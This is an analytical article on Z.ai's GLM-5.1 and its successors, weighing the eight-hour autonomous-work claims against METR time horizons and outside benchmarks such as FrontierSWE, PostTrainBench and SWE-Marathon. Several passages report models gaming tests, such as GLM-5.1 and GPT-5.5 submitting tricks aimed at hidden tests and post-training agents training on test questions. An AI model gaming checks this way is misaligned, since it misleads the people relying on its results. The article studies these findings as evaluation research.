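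Counting passed checks also favours breadth. If a test has five checks for each of 50 apps, a model that builds all 50 badly and passes three checks on each gets 150 points out of 250. A model that builds 20 excellent apps gets 100, although many people would prefer its desktop. An evaluator can capture such preferences by showing people two desktops side by side and asking which is better. This takes more time than counting checks, and people who look for only a few minutes will mostly judge appearance.

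Z.ai has not published a grade for the desktop from either method. The claim of more than 50 completed apps may come from a check by its agents, but Li didn't give their pass rates.

He later published scores for app development, which Backlist reproduces. GLM-5.1 got 21 out of 70, GLM-5.2 got 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 56. Li described this kind of development as a demanding long-horizon task, so the scores are probably a better guide than the desktop to what GLM-5.1 usually achieves. They are Z.ai's own figures, but the company had little reason to make its older model look good. A model that scores 30% could still produce an impressive desktop in a single long run, especially if Z.ai chose its best one to show.

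### Working software and maintainable code

Clicking through the apps doesn't show how good the code behind them is. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spend a week building a web browser, and they produced more than three million lines of Rust. The Decoder reports that the code was almost impossible to maintain, and that the Software Improvement Group, which assesses software quality, placed it in the bottom 5% of the systems it had evaluated.

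Maintainability is how easily people can understand a program and change it safely. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 7,500 hours to read Cursor's browser once, or nearly four years of full-time work. If the same logic appears in 20 places, someone who corrects it in one may leave the other 19 wrong. A user who opens the program won't notice these problems, at least at first.

The two projects differ too much for Cursor's rating to apply to GLM-5.1's desktop. Hundreds of agents can easily duplicate one another's work, while GLM-5.1 apparently worked alone. A browser engine is also far more complex than a set of small web apps. But both projects ran for a long time and emphasized visible results, which gives a model little reason to tidy up code that already works.

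In its column, Z.ai shows a video of GLM-5.1's commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and stresses that they were substantial changes to the system, not patches of four or five lines. This is a mild warning sign, because programmers usually prefer small commits, which are easier to review and undo. Large commits are normal at the start of a project, but eight hours of them would make it difficult to find the change that introduced a bug.

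### What outsiders can check

Z.ai does not appear to have released the desktop's code, the harness or a live demo. Soon after the launch, one commenter on Hacker News called the desktop "a big claim without the source and prompting", and another asked Z.ai to share the harness. The third-party summary *GLM-5.1*, edited in September 2026, still notes that Z.ai has not disclosed all the prompts, tool records, failures and costs of its long runs. Kyoske2 and Leiter both put their desktops online for anyone to try, and Z.ai's 4.8 MB web application would be just as easy to host.

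An outsider with the code could settle most of the open questions in an hour or two: how many apps there are, whether the VPN manager does anything, which parts came from existing libraries, and whether the terminal runs real programs. The commit history would show what the model added in each hour.

Even without Z.ai's files, someone could attempt a replication, because the model's weights are public and Li has shown a one-sentence prompt. Nobody seems to have published an attempt, though the cost would be modest. If the model read an average of 60,000 tokens at each of 1,200 steps, it would read 72 million tokens. At Novita AI's launch prices, these would cost about $19 if all of them were cached from earlier steps and $101 if none were. Two million tokens of output would add about $9. For a few hundred dollars, a tester could run GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 several times each with the same prompt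 and review loop, and find out whether the older model really stops at a taskbar.

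## What "eight hours" measures

Z.ai promoted GLM-5.1 above all as a model that can work for eight hours. The figure tells a reader how long the model was busy, but not how much it did or how hard the task was. Those are separate quantities:

- Running time is how long the model works on a task by the clock.
- The step count is the number of tool calls or turns it makes in that time.
- Human task time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task.

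Z.ai switches between these measures in its statements. In the post that VentureBeat quotes, Lou first compares models by their number of steps, then calls "autonomous work time" perhaps the most important curve after scaling laws (the regular pattern by which models improve with size and training). *GLM-5.1 Open Source* describes long-horizon ability as "how long a model can independently complete human tasks", which could mean either the model's running time or the time the tasks take a human.

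### Eight hours on a one-hour task

The time a model spends on a task can differ widely from the time a programmer would need, as two invented runs illustrate. In the first, a web shop charges sales tax twice on some orders because of a faulty line of code that a programmer would find in about an hour. The model rewrites the tax rules, then the shopping basket, then the database code, testing and rejecting one wrong theory after another, and repairs the line after eight hours. In the second, a company wants to move its payroll program to a new database, which would take a programmer a full day. The model reads the code, rewrites 30 database queries, runs the tests and finishes within an hour.

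| Task | Running time | Steps | Human task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bug | 8 hours | 900 | 1 hour |
| Payroll program | 1 hour | 80 | 8 hours |

A company could truthfully advertise the first run as eight hours of autonomous work, although the second model did the bigger job. The payroll run is also more typical. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go.

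### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR rates models by how long tasks take humans. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time.

The method starts with a set of tasks. METR's suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer automatically. Zixuan Li showed five of them in the Conffab talk:

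| Task | Human task time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from examples how to convert a data file, and write the script | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool that tests trades on past data, aiming for 30 times | 8 hours |

METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 40, 60 and 90 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

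The model attempts each task six times, in a harness and within limits on tokens and time. METR searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the original version, the probability p that a model completes a task with human task time t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to large groups of similar tasks. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

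With t in hours, a hypothetical model with α = 1.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2², or four hours. Its curve predicts 92% success on 15-minute tasks, 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 48 minutes.

Even at a model's horizon, its chance of success usually varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

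The formula does not include the model's running time. METR says explicitly that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. A model that finishes a four-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes much longer, provided both stay within the limits.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses human time because agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.1 to overcome much the same weakness, so a METR horizon would be a good test of its claim.

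### Z.ai's METR statement

In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Z.ai claims that no other open model can keep working for eight hours "under the same evaluation criteria on the METR leaderboard." It names Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the few other models that can.

METR does not appear to have measured GLM-5.1 or any later GLM model. Its log of additions, which runs from March 2025 to 8 May 2026, includes open models from DeepSeek, Qwen, OpenAI and Moonshot AI but no GLM model. METR updated its tests in November 2026, and Newsroom America's report on the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), doesn't mention a GLM model either.

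The phrase "same evaluation criteria" could mean that Z.ai applied METR's method itself. But some of METR's tasks are private, so Z.ai would have needed access to them or a comparable set with its own human timings. The column gives no horizon, success rate or list of tasks.

More likely, Z.ai compared two different quantities. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by early March, and Z.ai may have compared its own eight-hour runs with that number. This would be like comparing the running time of the tax-bug run with the human task time of the payroll program.

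The desktop would not count as a 160-hour task under METR's rules, although Z.ai estimates that it equals a week's work for four developers. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The desktop has 50 apps, which works out to about three hours per app, and a developer can write a calculator without knowing how the games work. The window system and the shared files tie some of the work together, but most of the desktop looks like many short tasks. Even if it counted as one long task, a single success would not be enough to fit a curve.

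GLM-5.1's horizon could still be above eight hours. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some releases. For an open model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data. Even if GLM-5.1 were on the list, the absence of open rivals there would be weak evidence that none existed.

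### METR's figures for leading models

The estimates below are for leading models before and around GLM-5.1's release. The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, a METR employee.

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
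| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the eight hours Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.1, so METR's data could not establish with that confidence that even Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours.

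Errors in the human timings add to the uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate is much more stable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

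In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Its November update therefore added longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and notes in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so figures from the new suite are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

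Some of the very long horizons now cited are extrapolations. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites one that converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons. It gives the best models of 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam compares this with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google and finds it 133 and 177 times too long, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

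The gap exists partly because the kinds of work differ. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. GLM-5.1's database and GPU runs had goals that a program could score, so success in them is a poor guide to how the model would do in an ordinary week at a software company.

### Li's objections to human time

Li presented METR's definition in the Conffab talk and argued that it may not suit tasks with objective goals. He began with speed, showing a slide of chips that generate from 230 tokens per second per user (NVIDIA's H200) to 16,960 (the Taalas HC1), a 74-fold range. He said the same model could finish a task in ten seconds or need more than two hours, depending on the chip.

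This is a sound objection to using running time as a measure. If the desktop run had consisted entirely of generating text, a chip 74 times as fast would have cut the eight hours to six and a half minutes. But METR measures how long a task takes a human, which doesn't depend on the chip. Li's argument therefore weakens Z.ai's eight-hour slogan more than METR's horizon. Speed could affect a horizon only indirectly, for example if a slow model ran out of time during a test.

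Li suggested that tokens or turns may be more meaningful measures for agents than time. They don't depend on the chip, but a model can waste them just as easily, as the 900 steps on the tax bug show.

He also objected to the target in METR's eight-hour example, asking why it was a 30-fold speedup rather than a twofold or hundredfold one. An engineer might find a twofold gain in ten seconds, while a hundredfold gain could take a year, ten years or forever.

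This objection is stronger because METR's scoring counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. A model that falls just short of the target scores the same as one that achieves nothing, and exceeding the target by a lot earns nothing extra. With a pass mark of 10,000 QPS, GLM-5.1's vector database run would have counted as a success around iteration 170, and the later doubling in speed would not have changed the score. An evaluator could fix this and still use human time as the measure by recording how long engineers take to reach each of several speedups and comparing the model's best result with those times.

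### Judging a model against itself

Li would rather give a model an open-ended instruction, such as to optimize a kernel as much as possible, and see whether it keeps finding meaningful improvements. He says what matters is "whether you can exceed yourself". This test doesn't require an arbitrary target or paid experts. GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 did well by this measure in the GPU run, because they were still improving after GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 had levelled off.

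Its weakness is that a poor start leaves more room for improvement. Suppose one model makes a program 1.2 times as fast, then 1.5, 1.8 and finally 2 times, while another makes it three times as fast on the first attempt and finds nothing more. The first model improved on its own best result three times, but its final program is slower than the second model's.

Li largely conceded this point when he said he prefers models that need fewer rounds, because "today we care more about token efficiency." By that standard, a model can be better even if its curve flattens almost immediately. So the improvement has to be judged alongside the final result and the number of rounds it took. Readers can do this with Z.ai's chart of the GPU run, which plots speedup against turns.

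METR's measure also compares a model's work with a person's. A rising curve doesn't show whether a skilled engineer would have needed an afternoon or a month to make the same progress. Z.ai has published no human timings for its vector database task, so nobody can convert the 655 iterations into hours of engineering. Nor can the gains be compared directly across tasks, because a 6.9-fold gain on a database and a 3.6-fold gain on GPU code measure different things.

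Human time provides a measure of task difficulty, though an uneven one. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's measure combines repeated attempts at many tasks, including failures, whereas Z.ai's database curve follows a single run.

Neither measure can be used to grade the desktop, which had no score. METR has started to use human judges for such work. In one task from the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

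## Tests of GLM-5.1 and its successors outside the three runs

If GLM-5.1 had become better at long work in general, it should also do better on long tasks that Z.ai did not choose. GLM-5.1 came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on general coding tests but scored well below it on most benchmarks whose tasks take many hours. Two months later, GLM-5.2 closed much of that gap.

### Scores from the months after the launch

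The most favourable outside result came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding tests, gave GLM-5.1 53 points and Opus 4.6 51. Both models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, which if anything should have suited Anthropic's own model, Opus, better. A two-point gap is too small to rank the models, but GLM-5.1's score put it among the best coding agents of that spring.

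User votes produced similar results. On the site Arena, people compare the output of two models without knowing which is which. GLM-5.1 reached a rating of 1,530 on its Code leaderboard within days of the model's release, compared with 1,542 for Opus 4.6. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 12-point lead means Opus 4.6 would win about 52% of their direct comparisons.

Z.ai itself reported two less favourable results on longer work. In Vending Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and its score is the money it has at the end. GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634 and Opus 4.6 with $8,018. NL2Repo asks a model to write a whole code repository from a description. GLM-5.1 scored 42.7 and Opus 4.6 scored 49.8. These figures are probably fair to Opus 4.6, because a company has little reason to publish tests that its model loses.

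### Early users

People who tried the model in April disagreed about it in the Hacker News thread *GLM-5.1*. DeathArrow enjoyed using it in the open-source harness OpenCode and planned to cancel a Cursor subscription. clark1013 had used it in place of GPT-5.4 for a few days without trouble. RickHull, who subscribed to Z.ai's "Coding Lite" plan, found it useless for serious work and said it went in circles, reversed its own decisions and inserted Chinese characters.

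RickHull suspected that Z.ai was serving a quantized copy of the model, but subscribers have no way to check this. If it was true, the service caused the problem, and someone running the published weights would not have had it.

Other users saw the model become incoherent once a conversation passed roughly 100,000 tokens, about half of its context window. That complaint is easier to believe because the GLM-5 Team had measured a drop in the previous model's accuracy at about the same length. Z.ai's harness may have cleared old material from the context before it caused problems, which ordinary users' harnesses may not have done.

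The tester Gertlabs found that GLM-5.1 did better when it wrote an answer in a single attempt than when it worked as an agent, with tools and chances to revise. One would expect the opposite from a model built for long tasks. These reports are all anecdotes from people with different plans, harnesses and programs, so they can't show how common any of the problems was.

No outsider appears to have published a repeat of any of the three runs. The closest substitutes are FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon, benchmarks that set many long tasks under common rules.

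### FrontierSWE

The company Proximal published the first version of FrontierSWE, which had 17 tasks, in April 2026. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) used 15 of them and describes several. In one, the agent rewrites Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig, without network access and without reusing any of the existing program. Nine of the 15 are performance tasks, the category closest to Z.ai's database and GPU runs.

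The benchmark's score was then called dominance. It appears to be the percentage of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against the other models tested. An early list on CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, fits this reading. The scores of its 11 models average 50, as win percentages must, because every win for one model is a loss for another.

Z.ai's model card for its next model, *GLM 5.2* on Hugging Face, gives GLM-5.1 a dominance score of 30.5, which suggests that it won about three comparisons in ten. Opus 4.6 scored 61 on the CodeSOTA list. The two lists cover different models, which shifts every score. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 83 on the CodeSOTA list and 75.1 on Z.ai's. Even if Opus 4.6 dropped by as much, it would still be more than 20 points ahead of GLM-5.1. The gap between those two models looks much wider here than in Z.ai's GPU run.

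### PostTrainBench

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which is called post-training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can do post-training on its own.

The agent gets a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It has to find its own training data and write its own code. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

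One published run shows what persistence involves here. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model called Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions:

1. It started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours the job was 38% complete, and it timed out.
2. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. The trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
3. It trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

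The run lasted nine hours and 20 minutes but took only 104 turns, because the GPU was training for most of that time. A poor first plan used up more than half of the budget, and the model could not recover it by persisting.

The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 ÷ (score of the official model − score of the base model)

where the official model is the version that the base model's own developer post-trained. On competition maths the official models score 29.2 and the base models 1.7, a difference of 27.5. On function calling, which tests whether a model can write correct requests to other software, the difference is 83.5. A point gained in maths therefore counts about three times as much.

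In March, Opus 4.6 led with 23.2, and GLM-5 had 13.9. Z.ai's card later gave GLM-5.1 a score of 20.1, about two thirds of the way from GLM-5 to Opus 4.6. This supports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.1 was better at sustained work than GLM-5, although GLM-5 had only one run per task. The harness may also have contributed to the gain. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own Codex but only 7.7 in OpenCode, the harness Rank and colleagues used for GLM-5.

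However, 20.1 is a low score compared with the official models' average of 51.1. The base models averaged 7.5 without training, but 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. GLM-5.1 had ten hours and a GPU for each task, yet gained only two points over adding examples to the prompt, which takes much less compute.

### One pass in a hundred attempts

GLM-5.1 did worst on SWE-Marathon, the benchmark with the largest tasks. Desai, Hu and colleagues (*SWE-Marathon*, 2026) collected 20 software projects that they estimate would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours. They can usually see some tests, but they are graded on stricter hidden ones, and nearly every task gives no partial credit. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, and none passed 30% of its attempts.

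Z.ai's card gives GLM-5.1 a score of 1.0%. Desai and colleagues ran the model 100 times, so presumably one run passed. If so, the model failed all five attempts on 19 of the 20 tasks.

Some of those tasks resemble Z.ai's demonstrations. In one, the agent writes a GPU kernel for an operation in AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures. The kernel has to pass 20 correctness checks and then run within 10.4 milliseconds on an H100 for each of ten input sizes. In five other tasks, the agent builds a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel. For three of these, a second AI agent uses the copy in a browser and grades it, much as Li said Z.ai's own agents do. One Slack copy passed all its server tests, but the browser agent found that users couldn't get past the registration window.

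Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a lot of partial work earns no credit. In one attempt, GLM-5.1 had to write a Java language server, the program that gives a code editor its suggestions and error messages. It was still working when the three-hour limit ended the run. Its server passed 42.8% of the main tests, and several functions were barely implemented. The attempt scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at a C compiler, which passed 778 of 780 visible tests.

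The test conditions may also have lowered GLM-5.1's score. It ran only in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, while several rivals also ran in their makers' own products. In Terminus 2, 32% of all tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same attempt, and the harness accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers examined. Agents also did not know their time limit. In Z.ai's database run, GLM-5.1 had no time limit and used a harness built for the task. The 1% result is therefore compatible with the earlier results, but it shows that GLM-5.1 is far from completing large projects reliably.

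SWE-Marathon's results on cheating are more encouraging. The researchers used a language model to check every attempt for tricks aimed at the tests. GLM-5.1 tried such tricks in four of its 100 attempts and submitted programs containing them in two, compared with 52 of 200 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's defences caught them all. This is indirect but useful evidence about whether GLM-5.1 cheated in the GPU run.

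### The difficulties Z.ai named

When Z.ai released GLM-5.1, it listed three unsolved problems: getting the model to abandon dead ends sooner, stay coherent over thousands of tool calls, and judge its own work when there is no metric. SWE-Marathon suggests that other companies' models have the same problems.

Agents often got stuck repeating the same tool call. In most harnesses, some attempts had ten or more identical calls in a row, and one attempt in Terminus 2 had 877. In Claude Code, 41.9% of the attempts with the shortest such series passed, compared with 3.2% of those with the longest.

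The effect of losing coherence is harder to separate from that of task difficulty. Terminus 2 had to summarize the context in 71 scored attempts, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of the rest. Summarizing may have lost important details, or the hardest tasks may have filled the context more often. Either way, the problem would affect GLM-5.1 more than most models, because its context window was about a fifth the size of several rivals'.

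Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures on ten of the tasks, and it judged the agent's own testing too weak in 524 of them. In one case, Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. All 34,212 of its own tests passed, so it submitted its work, but the official tests also included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected. Z.ai describes self-assessment as a problem for tasks without a metric. These tasks had a metric, but the agents couldn't see all of it and had to guess the rest.

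In the same classification, agents stopped too early in only 7.6% of the failures, submitted faulty code in 41.6% and ran out of time in 31.4%. The persistence that Z.ai emphasizes would therefore prevent few of these failures unless the model also chose better approaches and tested them more thoroughly.

### GLM-5.2 in June

GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June with a context window of one million tokens. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* calls it a substantial leap in long-horizon ability, and the benchmark results support this claim. The scores below come from Z.ai's card.

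| Benchmark | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Who tested GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (dominance) | 30.5 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 75.1 | Proximal |
| PostTrainBench | 20.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 | PostTrainBench's team |
| SWE-Marathon | 1.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% | Abundant AI |

According to the card for a compressed version of the model, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, each benchmark's makers ran the test and Z.ai published the results. (Abundant AI employs several of the people behind SWE-Marathon.) The results are therefore better evidence than Z.ai's own April demonstrations. The card gives a context window of one million tokens for the tests, which can't apply to GLM-5.1, so the older model's scores must come from a different set-up.

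The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* gives GLM-5.2's FrontierSWE dominance score as 74.4 percent. If dominance measures wins over other models, the score doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 completed three quarters of the tasks. SWE-Marathon does report completed tasks, and GLM-5.2 passed half as often as Opus 4.8 on that benchmark.

Its one-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Marathon means little. The standard error of a pass rate p over n attempts is

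√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which for 13% of 100 attempts is 3.4 points. The improvement over GLM-5.1 is 12 points, too large to be luck.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) confirms a large gain on a broader set of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the company's Intelligence Index, 11 points above GLM-5.1, although the two models are the same size. GLM-5.1 had also scored 51 in April, but on an earlier version of the index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Artificial Analysis measured 78% for GLM-5.2 and about 62% for GLM-5.1. Z.ai had reported slightly higher figures of 81.0% and 63.5%.

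Some of the gain came from more computation. GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task on the index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. This conflicts with Li's wish for models that reach the same result with less effort, though Z.ai says GLM-5.2 is also clearly better at coding when both models use a similar number of tokens.

GLM-5.2 also behaved better on SWE-Marathon than its cheating in training would suggest. Desai saw it look for shortcuts in only 3 of 100 attempts, and it never submitted one. Z.ai's filter may have worked, or the model may have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

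### The position at the end of 2026

The August figures for GLM-5.3 are less informative about long tasks. Z.ai claimed a 50% gain on a coding benchmark, according to TechNode, but a percentage gain alone doesn't show how the model would rank on the three benchmarks above.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a new version of the benchmark, introduced in September, with 34 tasks, up to 20 hours for each and five attempts per model. All models now run in the same simple harness, and the main score is the average result on a scale from 0 to 100%. A model's score therefore no longer depends on which other models took part, but nobody can convert GLM-5.1's 30.5 to the new scale.

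Z.ai made GLM-5.4, the newest model in the family, available on 23 November. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) explains that the model passes each token through some of its layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai had not yet released the weights but said it would after more safety work. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model can also process images. In a task like the desktop run, it could look at the windows and icons it had made, which GLM-5.1 could not do.

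On 1 December the Chinese technology site Leiphone compared GLM-5.4 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on creative programming tasks in *实测GLM-5.4*. It preferred GLM-5.4's city at night, layout of game controls and video effects. These are judgements of taste on a few small projects, so they don't show how the model handles a long one.

Newer models have also overtaken the rivals in Z.ai's April comparisons. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) published PostTrainBench results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

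| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5 |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 19.9 |
| Official post-trained model | 44.8 |

These scores are for one base model, so they aren't comparable with the four-model averages above, but the ranking shows how quickly the field advanced. The agents don't include GLM-5.1 or Opus 4.6. The researchers built their own system around GLM-5.2.

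Long projects remain difficult for the newer models too. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code. Each request would be several hours' work, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code, so an early design mistake makes the later steps harder. The best model solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. GLM-5.1 also built its desktop on its own earlier code, but it chose what to add next instead of being given requests, so it could avoid anything its design made awkward.
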